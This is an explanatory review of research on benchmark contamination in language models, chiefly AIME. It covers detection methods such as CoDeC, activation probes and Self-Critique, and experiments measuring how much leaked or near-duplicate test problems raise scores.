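*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) proposed CoDeC, a method based on the idea that an example from an unfamiliar dataset helps a model predict the next item by showing the style and format. A model trained on the dataset has already learned these, and the example may disrupt what it has memorised.

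1. Measure the average log-probability of each item on its own.
2. Put another randomly chosen item from the same dataset in front of it and measure again, counting only the tokens of the original item.
3. Subtract the first value from the second to get the change, Δ.
4. Calculate the share of the *N* items for which Δ is negative.

*CoDeC score = (number of items with Δ < 0) / N*

Here is an invented example with five problems.

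| Problem | Alone | After another problem | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.90 | −1.75 | +0.15 |
| 2 | −2.10 | −2.02 | +0.08 |
| 3 | −0.60 | −0.85 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −1.70 | −1.74 | −0.04 |
| 5 | −2.30 | −2.05 | +0.25 |

Confidence fell on two of the five problems, so the score is 40%. The tiny drop on problem 4 counts as much as the large one on problem 3, the only problem that was unusually easy for the model to predict.

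Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and scores below 60% as no evidence of contamination in general. They also recommend comparing models, since a score far above those of other models is suspicious too. They tested more than 40 models on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, including these:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 84% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 6% |
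| Devstral-Small-2507 | 60% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 0% |
| Pythia-12B | 0% | 3% |

The Qwen2.5 result is the most convincing. The model came out between the two exams, and its score fell by 56 points, far more than the margin of error of about 19 points for two sets of 30 problems. The result also agrees with the partial-prompt test, in which a related Qwen model reproduced some 2024 problems.

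Other scores show that the method can easily mislead. Llama-3.1-8B was released in 2024, so it cannot have been trained on the 2025 exam, yet the method gave it a score of 62% for that exam, as high as Qwen2.5-7B's score for the 2024 exam. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 69% for the 2025 exam, although Microsoft had finalised its training data before the exam took place. The small number of problems adds to the uncertainty, since Zawalski and colleagues found that scores become stable at around 100 items.

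Familiarity with the AIME in general could explain these high scores. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove a dataset was in the training data. When they trained a Pythia model on part of MMLU, the general-knowledge test, its score also became very high on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. A model trained on decades of past AIMEs could likewise get a high score on a new one.

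However, CoDeC can sometimes distinguish questions a model was trained on from similar ones it wasn't. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's CoDeC score was 100% on GSM8K's training questions and 27% on its test questions. Alibaba had deliberately included the training questions in the model's training data and removed material that overlapped with the test questions. This is better evidence for the method than its main reported AUC of 99.9%, which comes from separating whole datasets as different as Wikipedia and newly published benchmarks.

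Low scores are hard to interpret too, especially for large models. Zawalski and colleagues found that the largest models generally score lowest, and suggest that these models rely less on memorisation. But Qwen3-14B scored only 7% on AIME 2024, although its base version had reproduced 10 of the 30 problems in the partial-prompt test. Versions of the same model usually get similar CoDeC scores, so the method may well have missed this memorisation. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored above 99% on every dataset, because it tended to end the text and start reasoning or chatting.

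*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, October 2026) uses CoDeC to check its own test sets, which did not include the AIME. Qwen3-4B's CoDeC scores were 45.9% on MATH and 28.2% on GSM8K, compared with 14.9% and 1.3% for Pythia-1.4B. The paper concludes that much of the MATH test set is solvable by recall, which goes too far because CoDeC measures familiarity with the text of the problems, not whether a model can produce their answers.

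They also scored a version of GSM8K that kept the word problems but redefined the arithmetic operations in each prompt. All five models scored 0%. Since the word problems hadn't changed, the likely reason is that every prompt now included similar definitions, and an example from the same set made those definitions easier to predict. An AIME tester should therefore remove any shared instructions and score only the text of the problems.

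### Reading activity inside the network

As a model processes text, each layer passes on a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers can train one to separate suspect problems from problems that the model hasn't seen, but the probe will use any difference between the two sets, including style.

Braun's proposal, published in August 2026, tries to remove the effect of style and other confounding factors. The tester collects twice as many unseen problems as suspect ones and records the model's activations at the end of each question, before the answer. If the activations were recorded later, the probe might detect how well the model can answer the question instead of whether it has seen it. The tester then measures how accurately the probe separates suspect problems from unseen ones at each layer.

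For a baseline, the tester splits the unseen problems into two groups that differ in some surface feature and trains a probe to separate those. Neither group was in the training data, so any success must come from the text itself. If *A* is the probe's accuracy on the suspect problems at a given layer, *B* is the baseline accuracy and *w* is the layer's weight, then:

*T = Σ w × (A − B), summed over all layers*

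The weights sum to zero, so *T* depends on how accuracy changes from layer to layer, not on its overall level. Braun first tried subtracting the accuracy of a separate style classifier. In simulations with no contamination, that version gave false positives between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on how many features the classifier used. To judge whether *T* is unusually large, the tester shuffles the labels many times and recalculates *T* after each shuffle.

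Braun did not detect contamination in any of his tests on real models. Four tests compared Pythia's training data with matching held-out texts, and none gave a significant result. Two others used WikiMIA, where results are inconclusive under the protocol because style alone separates the two groups of texts.

The hardest test used a model that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated with questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. They had chosen the questions at random, so those included in training were comparable to those left out. Braun ran four comparisons, two with questions included 7 times and two with questions included 50 times. Only one comparison, with questions included 7 times, gave a significant result (*p* = 0.0075). The baseline varied more than the shuffled results did, and when he allowed for this, *p* rose to 0.0745.

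Activations may still contain traces of memorised problems that this method is too insensitive to find. But the method used 1,000 seen questions here, while an AIME tester would have only 30 and would also need 60 comparable problems that the model had never seen.

### Contamination in reasoning models

Most of these detectors predate models that reason at length. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten of them on models they had contaminated themselves. They randomly chose half the problems in each of six benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and had a strong reasoning model write solutions. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these solutions, along with other material. They applied the detectors to the trained model's own answers, because an outside tester wouldn't have the solutions used in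 training.

Some detectors worked fairly well at this point. Wang and colleagues then trained the model on other problems using GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The table gives AUCs for Min-K% and for LiRA, which compares the model with a reference model and assumes that the tester knows roughly what kind of data the developer used.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
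| Min-K%, average of six benchmarks | 75.0% | 61.3% |
| Min-K%, AIME 2024 | 75.6% | 65.6% |
| Min-K%, AIME 2025 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| LiRA, average of six benchmarks | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| LiRA, AIME 2024 | 82.0% | 87.8% |
| LiRA, AIME 2025 | 100.0% | 70.2% |

The AIME figures are very uncertain because each compares only 15 seen problems with 15 unseen ones. With so few problems, a detector that only guessed would score anywhere from about 29% to 71%. The averages are more reliable, and they fell for both methods. After a longer run of 156 training steps, Min-K% and similar methods scored close to chance.

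The model kept most of the boost to its scores, so it hadn't simply forgotten the problems. Wang and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, the limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. The model was already confident in its correct answers to the seen problems, so its confidence had more room to rise on the unseen ones. Clipping makes the training favour these larger increases, which shrinks the difference in confidence that detectors rely on.

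The mathematical argument assumes reinforcement learning on the test problems themselves, but the training in the table used other problems. A direct comparison of training with and without clipping is better evidence. The AUC of a detector based on average log-probability fell from 75.5% to 61.3% with clipping, but only to 73.3% without it.

In a second experiment, they trained four models that could already reason at length only on the chosen half of the problems, with full chains of thought. This contamination was hard to detect even without reinforcement learning afterwards. Average AUCs ranged from 55% to 62% for Min-K% and from 52% to 66% for LiRA.

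The models' confidence had risen by similar amounts on both halves of the problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned methods that carried over to similar problems instead of memorising particular solutions. If so, the detectors missed real exposure, but some of that exposure had not led to memorisation.

### Problems seen only in reinforcement learning

A developer may also use AIME problems for reinforcement learning. The model then trains on its own attempts, so no fixed text becomes more probable in the way that Min-K% is designed to detect.

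*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector called Self-Critique. It is based on the expectation that a model repeatedly rewarded on a problem will settle into one line of reasoning for that problem and tend to keep using it even when asked for a different one.

1. Have the model solve the problem, always choosing the most probable token.
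2. Show the model its own solution and ask for one that follows a different line of reasoning.
3. Measure the model's uncertainty at each token of both solutions and compare the two sequences.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token:

*entropy = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all possible next tokens v*

The score is the cosine similarity of the two entropy sequences multiplied by the ratio of the shorter solution's length to the longer one's. If the similarity is 0.75 and the solutions have 800 and 1,000 tokens, the score is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. A higher score suggests that the model was trained on the problem during reinforcement learning.

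Tao and colleagues added 15 problems from each of the 2024 and 2025 AIMEs to about 46,000 other training problems and kept the remaining 30 AIME problems as unseen controls. Self-Critique's AUC was 72% on both exams for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 67% and 61% for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, and 76% and 72% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Min-K% scored between 40% and 49%.

All six of Self-Critique's results are above 50%, which is encouraging. But each is based on only 15 seen and 15 unseen problems, so most are close to or within the range that guessing could produce. If every model trained on the same 15 problems from each exam, the results also aren't independent. Even an AUC of 76% is too low to say with confidence whether a model saw a particular problem.

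Exposure during pretraining may also hide the signal. On GSM8K, which is widely available online, Self-Critique's AUC was 59% for the full test set but 88% for the 10% of problems with the weakest signs of pretraining exposure. Old AIME problems are widely available too, so the method may work less well on them than on new ones.

### What outsiders can run on closed models

| Method | What the tester needs | Possible on a closed model? |
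|---|---|---|
| Min-K%, CoDeC | Probability of every token in a supplied problem | Only if the developer provides it |
| Order test | Probability of a whole supplied exam | Only if the developer provides it |
| Activation probe | Activations at every layer | No |
| Self-Critique | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each step of the model's own solution | Only if the developer provides them |

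Braun recommends the order test for closed models because it doesn't need their parameters, but the test does need the probability that the model assigns to a text the tester supplies. When a model doesn't provide these probabilities, Zawalski and colleagues suggest estimating them by sampling its output many times. The rare tokens that matter most would require an extremely large number of samples. A token with a probability of 0.001 appears about once in 1,000 samples, so estimating that one token's probability to within about 10% takes around 100,000 samples.

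Self-Critique needs less access to token probabilities. On AIME 2025, Tao and colleagues got an AUC of 70% using only the three most probable tokens at each step, compared with 72% using the top 50. However, the tester also needs to see the model's solution, and developers of closed reasoning models may hide the chain of thought or show only a summary.

Wang and colleagues ask developers to release versions of their models from intermediate stages of training, so that testers can look for contamination before reinforcement learning hides it. For a closed model, only the developer can run that check.

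## How far training on a problem raises the score

A tester who can prove that a model was trained on an AIME problem still doesn't know how much that raised its score. To measure the effect, researchers deliberately add test problems to one model's training data and compare its score with that of a model trained without them. They know what each model was trained on, so they don't need detectors, which can miss contamination after reinforcement learning.

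### Copies of a benchmark in pretraining

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed experiment of this kind in mathematics, reported in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small language models from scratch on educational web pages mixed with copies of the MATH test set (5,000 contest problems with solutions). The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, and the number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162. Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text, so the total amount of training stayed the same.

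With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as low as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, their accuracy jumped almost to its maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

These numbers don't carry over directly to frontier models. One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens, and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. A hundred copies therefore made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and 20% of the smallest model's. A frontier developer is very unlikely to fill that much of its training text with one benchmark by accident, although a much larger model may need fewer copies to raise its score.

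Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems or changed their numbers. Accuracy fell to 0.04% or less, however many copies the models had seen, and the team concludes that the gains came from verbatim memorisation. That is convincing for these models, which were too small to solve MATH problems by any other means, but a frontier model could solve most of the altered problems without having memorised anything.

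The copies changed the models' token probabilities well before they raised scores. The researchers measured loss, which is the average log-probability with its sign reversed, so a lower loss means that the model finds the text more predictable. They fitted this curve for each number of copies:

*loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α)*

Here *C* is the amount of computation used in training, *C*₀ and *α* are fitted constants, and *E* is the loss that would remain after unlimited training. Without any copies, *E* was 3.594, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% per token. With 316 copies, *E* was 0.0347, which corresponds to about 97% per token. With a single copy, almost every model had a lower loss than the 3.594 predicted for unlimited training without copies.

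That limit is an extrapolation from five small models, so it is weak evidence of what a large model could achieve with clean data. The contrast with the scores is still useful because it shows that a single copy can make a problem's text noticeably more predictable, while ten copies hardly help the model solve it. Braun describes an earlier version of this distinction by Magar and Schwartz, who use "memorisation" for storing a test item and "exploitation" for using it to answer correctly.

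### Why long solutions are harder to recite

A language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it uses the probabilities unchanged.

Scores in the MATH experiment were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on ten copies or fewer, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

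A model that recites a solution can go wrong at any token. If it has a 99% chance of picking the right token each time, its chance of reciting 100 tokens correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For 400 tokens, the chance is 2%. At temperature 0, it would recite solutions of either length perfectly. The largest model showed a similar pattern after training on 316 copies. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced its accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

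In practice, a model often becomes more certain as it gets further into a familiar solution. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore describe the loss at token *t* as *E* + *A* × *t*^(−*α*), with new fitted values for *E*, *A* and *α*. The chance of reciting a solution of *T* tokens is then approximately:

*P(T) = exp(−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α))*

If *E* is well above zero, the chance falls exponentially with length. If *E* is close to zero and *α* is at most 1, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If *E* is close to zero and *α* is greater than 1, the model's predictions become near-certain so quickly that extra length barely lowers the chance. With *E* = 0, *A* = 0.5 and *α* = 2, for example, it never drops below 61%.

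Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that harder benchmarks such as the AIME might need more copies to produce the same boost, but they did not test this. It is plausible for complete solutions, which are often long and contain unusual steps, but less so for answers, which have at most three digits and leave the model very little room for error. In their experiment, the models learned each answer at the end of a solution and had to reproduce the solution to reach it. A page that prints the answer next to the problem could teach a more direct link between the two.

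### Stored answers that survive rewording

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tests recall of stored answers alone, using 2,048 purpose-built programming tasks that can't be solved by reasoning. Each task has a unique key and four possible values, and only a private list shows which value belongs to which key. A model that hasn't seen the list has a 25% chance of guessing correctly.

Half of the tasks use SQL, a database language, and half use Python. For each language, Singh trained two versions of Mistral 7B and two of Gemma 4 31B, both open models. One version saw the answers to half of that language's tasks and the other saw the answers to the rest, so each task could serve as its own control. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and language.

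The gains barely changed when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points). They were smaller but still clear when the structure of the data or code also changed (2.8 to 5.6 points). But in the MATH experiment, rewording removed the whole benefit. One likely reason for the difference is that Singh's reworded tasks kept the key, which the models could use as a cue. A reworded AIME problem usually keeps its unusual numbers, so a model could still recall a stored answer.

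The largest gain, 10.7 points over a 25% baseline, was modest. By the formula for the before/after gap, *m*(1 − *a*), it means the model could use about 14% of the answers, although it had seen each one 64 times in training. But Singh applied the trained changes at only 28% to 44% of full strength, so the model's capacity for storing answers could be much higher.

### What later training does to a leak

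The effect of a leak early in training can fade as training continues. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models for up to 16 times as long on new web text. This made MATH solutions more predictable for uncontaminated models but less predictable for heavily contaminated ones, as the leaked copies became a smaller share of the training data. The extra training began to make the solutions less predictable at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at one copy for a 93-million-parameter model.

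However, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) report in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* that the effect of a leak can return after it has faded. They gave small Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, another 25 billion tokens of pretraining. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of two test sets, GSM8K and MBPP (a collection of short Python tasks). Accuracy rose sharply after the leak, but by the end of the pretraining the contaminated models scored about the same as the clean ones.

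They then trained both versions on the benchmarks' official practice questions, which included no test questions. The contaminated models moved ahead again, by up to 4 points and by more than 2 in all but one case. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that the pretraining had only hidden the leaked information. If they are right, a tester who checks a model only after pretraining could miss contamination that affects the released version.

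The evidence is suggestive but not strong. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so at 60% accuracy the margin of error on a difference between two models is about 3.7 points, close to the largest gap. That margin doesn't include chance differences between training runs. But most of the gaps are in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The type of later training also seemed to matter. After training on worked solutions, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on GSM-Plus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into more general skill. GSM-Plus is weak support for this because its questions are edited versions of the leaked GSM8K questions. HumanEval is a better test because it is a separate set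 of Python tasks.

Schaeffer and colleagues also trained their models on practice problems. This lowered the loss on the MATH test set for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of it, but raised the loss for those that had seen more. It also lowered the loss on renumbered problems in 14 of 17 cases, so the heavily contaminated models seem to have been learning some mathematics while forgetting the solutions they had memorised. These findings and those of Kocyigit and Yildirim can both be true, because Kocyigit and Yildirim used only five copies and compared contaminated models with clean ones instead of with the same models' earlier results.

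### AIME problems added on purpose

The most direct evidence on the AIME comes from Wang and colleagues, who contaminated models to test contamination detectors and recorded how the models' scores changed. In one comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on every problem in six benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and 2025, with long solutions written by a stronger model. The training data contained three copies of each problem and 10,000 other examples. They trained two other versions only on other examples.

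| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 other examples | 29.2% | 21.7% |
| 10,000 other examples plus the test problems | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1.2 million other examples | 62.5% | 60.0% |

The contaminated model gained 11 points on the 2024 exam and 18 on the 2025 exam. Those are large gains for a leaderboard, but the model still failed 60% of the problems it had trained on. By the same formula as before, it could use what it had stored for only about 15% of the 2024 problems and 23% of the 2025 problems. This may be because the model had to produce a long chain of reasoning before it reached the answer. It might have recalled more if it had been trained on the answers alone.

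In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models that could already reason at length on half of the problems from each exam, and the gains varied widely between models. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's score rose from 44.4% to 64.6%, but the 7B version's rose only from 39.3% to 42.6%. These scores cover the whole exam, so some of the gain could have come from problems that the models had not trained on.

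Adding AIME problems to reinforcement learning made almost no difference to scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 27.9% on the 2024 exam when the test problems were included in training and 26.7% when they were not. On the 2025 exam, the scores were 24.9% and 24.4%. The training was short, though, and a developer that ran it for thousands of steps might see a larger effect.

Further training on clean examples did not remove the advantage either. After four more passes, the contaminated Qwen model averaged 47.5% across the six benchmarks, compared with 47.2% before. The pretraining experiments, in which the effect of leaks did fade, used far more additional training.

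The model trained on 1.2 million other examples did much better than the contaminated one, so training on many other examples can raise the score more than training on the exam problems. But Wang and colleagues filtered their clean data by looking for matching 13-word sequences, which would miss most near-duplicates, so some of those examples may have been close variants of AIME problems.

### Near-duplicates in an open training set

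In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such relatives in the public training data of Olmo 3. They count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem, however different the wording. Their search had three steps.

1. They used a model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They did this for 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later stages.
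2. For each test problem, they selected candidates from the 0.1% of training texts with the most similar embeddings.
3. A Gemini model judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and a stronger Gemini model checked the ones it accepted.

The training data contained at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems checked from Codeforces, the programming contest site. For example, one MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another function that does the same thing with different code.

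Existing filters would have caught very few of these texts. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the three filters that Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5, and these removed 0.78% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.04% of the MBPP ones. All the methods they tried, combined, removed 10.9% and 0.6% respectively.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the first judge missed some duplicates. But false matches could also make the figures too high. In a manual check, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. The second judge should have removed many of these, but if even 1% of non-duplicates got past both judges, checking 100 candidates per problem would produce at least one false match for 63% of problems. The closest match was a duplicate for 28.4% of Codeforces problems, and this figure is less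 vulnerable to the error because it depends on only one candidate per problem.

The researchers trained Olmo 3 on exact copies or artificial near-duplicates of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves to measure the effect on scores. The table shows the results for MBPP and for MuSR, a set of reasoning questions about stories such as murder mysteries.

| Training | MuSR, practised half | MuSR, held-out half | MBPP, practised half | MBPP, held-out half |
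|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% | – | 46.4% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Near-duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the practised and unpractised halves, so memorised answers can't explain the gain. The model must have learned something that applies to MuSR questions in general. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the practised problems, as expected from memorisation, whereas near-duplicates helped with both halves. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, near-duplicates barely helped, and one kind lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

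Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalisation if it extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. For MuSR, their related benchmark was another set of detective stories, on which accuracy stayed at about 28%. Guessing would give about 24%, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. Training on near-duplicates of MBPP problems also raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like an ordinary improvement in programming.

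They also tried a more realistic rate of near-duplicates, with four for each practised MuSR problem among 10,000 training examples. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than clean versions on held-out problems, though part of Olmo 3's lead came from the clean version getting worse. The rate is based on how common duplicates of MBPP problems are, and many MBPP problems are elementary programming exercises. Near-duplicates of any one AIME problem are probably much rarer. Close versions of eight AIME 2025 problems were online, but nobody has measured how much such versions raise AIME scores.

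### From a stored answer to a learned method

These experiments cover a range of ways that training can help a model with a test problem. The 2025 AIME problem about the bases in which 17 divides 97 can illustrate them. Its answer is 70, but changing the numbers to 18 and 98 makes the answer 80.

| What the model learned | Likely result with 18 and 98 | What a correct answer of 70 fails to show |
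|---|---|---|
| The answer, 70 | 70, which is wrong | That the model can solve this problem |
| A full solution ending in 70 | Wrong, unless it can adapt the steps | That it could have found the solution itself |
| The method, from one near-duplicate | 80 | That it would do as well on a problem with no near-duplicate |
| Many methods, from thousands of contest problems | 80 | That it can solve unfamiliar kinds of problem |

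A memorised answer or solution clearly inflates a score, because it helps with only one problem. It is harder to decide whether a learned method also inflates the score.

A model that learned the method from one near-duplicate still has to recognise that it applies and carry it out with new numbers, as a student does after studying a worked example. But the exam is supposed to sample ability, and a near-duplicate makes one of the sampled problems unusually easy. Suppose eight of an exam's 30 problems have near-duplicates in the training data, and these raise the model's chance of solving each one from 60% to 90%. The model gains 2.4 problems on average, or 8 percentage points. Its score is then a fair prediction of how it will do on another exam with eight such problems, but is 6 points too high for an exam with only two.

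That objection mostly doesn't apply to training on thousands of problems, because the methods a model learns from them should help with any AIME. Phi-4-reasoning, for example, gained 15 points on the unseen 2025 exam after extra training on mathematics problems.

Nwadike and colleagues would still object to calling it better reasoning. They define reasoning as a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on what the previous steps have shown. They don't count following a familiar pattern, which they compare to "muscle memory". On this view, a high AIME score could show mainly that the developer had collected many AIME-style problems, and ranking two models by their scores could amount to comparing how much each had been trained on such problems.

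The effect of reasoning effort on AIME scores suggests that this is at most partly true. On the 2025 exam, o4-mini scored 30 points lower with low effort than with high effort. If practice had reduced most problems to a familiar pattern, extra reasoning should have made much less difference. A model that knows the methods may still have to search for the right one or the right combination, especially on the last few problems of the exam.

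Spiesberger and colleagues consider a more practical objection to their concern, which is that models may not need to generalise far beyond their training if developers can include every common task in it. A user whose problem resembles the training data then gets a good answer whether or not the model generalises further. They accept this, but argue that developers should be open about taking this approach, and that covering many familiar tasks may not be the same as handling new ones.

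After a model has practised on thousands of contest problems, its AIME score still measures how well it solves AIME problems. But the score is weaker evidence of general mathematical ability, because contest writers draw on a limited range of techniques and a model can practise nearly all of them. A student who reaches the AIME has usually worked through far fewer problems, so the same score from a student is better evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.
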